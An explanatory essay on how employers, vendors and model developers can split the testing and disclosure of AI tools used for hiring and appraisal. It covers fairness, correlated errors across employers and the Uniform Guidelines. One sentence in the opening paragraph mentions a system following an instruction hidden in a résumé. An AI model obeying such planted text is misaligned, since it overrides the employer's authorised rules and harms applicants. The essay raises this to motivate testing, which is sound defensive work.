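An employer can audit the system it plans to use instead of asking whether the underlying model is fit for HR. Roy and colleagues treat readiness as a property of that whole system, including its screening rules, prompts, answer format and permissions. They distinguish operational readiness, which means that the system assesses the evidence properly, from compliance readiness, which means that it lets only authorised people change the rules and reports its reasons consistently. An employer has to test both, because a system could rank candidates very well but still follow an instruction hidden in a résumé.

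The Uniform Guidelines contain an older version of the same idea. Evidence that supports using a test to pass or fail people may not be enough to support using it to rank them. An employer that buys a tool to screen out unqualified applicants and later uses its scores to choose the best eight would need new evidence, even if the software had not changed.

Raman and colleagues propose rules about what companies should study and disclose. The rules don't set a required ratio between groups, because Raman and colleagues think the right measure of fairness depends on the use. Under these rules, companies that supply models should study how their training decisions affect fairness later on, and disclose which businesses they supply. Companies that deploy models should disclose what they use them for, whether they have modified them, and how the system stores and uses personal information. They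 should also run tests before and after deployment.

Disclosing who supplies whom would help when something goes wrong. If an HR product gives older workers lower scores, the cause could be the model, the vendor's prompt or the employer's cutoff score, and each company can blame the others. An investigator who knew which other products ran on the same model could check whether they had the same problem.

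Raman and colleagues want deployers to collect information about the social groups that users belong to, so that researchers can find out whom a system serves badly. This proposal needs one change to work for employment, because the user in a performance review is the manager. The employer would need data on the people whom the model rates, and would have to keep those data from the managers who rate them.

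Raman and colleagues warn that collecting group data for such records can expose noncitizens and others to surveillance, and they suggest storing the data separately and limiting access. They also acknowledge that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability and that heavy requirements could favour large companies. A bakery with nine employees shouldn't have to produce the same audit as a national retailer, although a bad rating matters just as much to a worker there.

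### Who can test what

The work divides fairly naturally, because each company can see or change something that the others can't.

| Party | What it can test | What it should tell others | What it can't learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Common employment tasks in many simulated setups; effects of order, names and answer format; each new version against the last | Vendors and direct customers: known weaknesses, setups tested, size of any score gaps, coming model changes | Employers' cutoffs, their real records and what happened to workers |
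| Vendor | The finished product, with its prompts, screens and permissions; results pooled from many employers | Employers: uses tested and settings that require a new test. Developer: errors that seem to come from the model | Whether managers follow the instructions and how an employer acts on a score |
| Employer | Its own cutoff and records, how many errors its reviewers catch, and outcomes by group | Workers: that it uses AI and how to contest a result. Vendor: errors, complaints and new uses | Whether a flaw comes from the model, and whether other employers reject the same people |

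When an employer has too few cases to assess a procedure's impact, the Guidelines allow evidence of its impact when used "in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere". Vendors are in the best position to provide that evidence. A vendor could combine results from a hundred shops that use the same prompt, scale and cutoff. It couldn't simply add results from a shop that uses the score to choose whom to dismiss, because that shop doesn't use the score in the same manner.

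*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts work on language models, which typically looks for dangers that don't depend on a particular application, with traditional safety engineering. Engineers assess a self-driving car for specified roads, speed limits and weather. An HR vendor could similarly specify the jobs, languages, records and rating scales for which its tests provide evidence. An employer that then used the product for night-shift nurses or for layoffs would know it was outside those limits.

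Suppose a vendor has tested an appraisal tool on office workers, using a five-point scale, to help managers decide who needs training. An employer wants to use it to choose ten people for redundancy. The model developer's tests can show that the model is sensitive to the order of names, and the vendor's tests can show how often the tool's ratings change when someone runs the same file twice. Neither set of tests covers the new cutoff, the consequences of a mistake or how the employer's directors will treat the scores. The employer has to test those itself or leave the tool out of the decision.

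When a manager uses a chatbot directly, no vendor does the middle part of this work. The developer could do some of it by showing the chatbot's known weaknesses in the chat when someone asks for a rating. A manager can also run a few simple checks, such as removing the employee's name or asking the same question twice. These checks would expose a very unstable rating, but with only one employee's file, they couldn't reveal a small bias against a group.

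### Problems that appear only in use

Some harms arise only when many employers use the same model. Raman and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used model can affect the same people in one application after another. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,100. If they all use the same system and it makes the same mistakes each time, the chance is 1 in 5. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so none could detect the difference from its own records. A regulator, or a vendor that serves all five, would have to compare the employers' records.

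Other problems develop slowly. Managers may check recommendations carefully in the first month and barely look at them by the tenth. Employees may learn which phrases get them a good summary. Employers can notice these problems if they repeat the same tests regularly and whenever the model, prompt or purpose changes.

Complaints will reveal only some of the harm. Raman and colleagues note that incident reports depend on people recognising that a system has harmed them, and that people often don't recognise widespread, subtle harms. A rejected applicant, for example, typically gets no explanation. Employers therefore also need to review past decisions in bulk, including those nobody complained about.

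Past decisions still don't show an employer how the people it screened out would have performed. The employer could learn part of this by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants from just below the cutoff, with interviewers who don't know the scores. If those applicants did as well as the ones just above it, the employer would have good reason to stop treating the cutoff as a measure of ability. It could then share the result with the vendor, and the vendor with the developer, neither of which could have obtained it alone.
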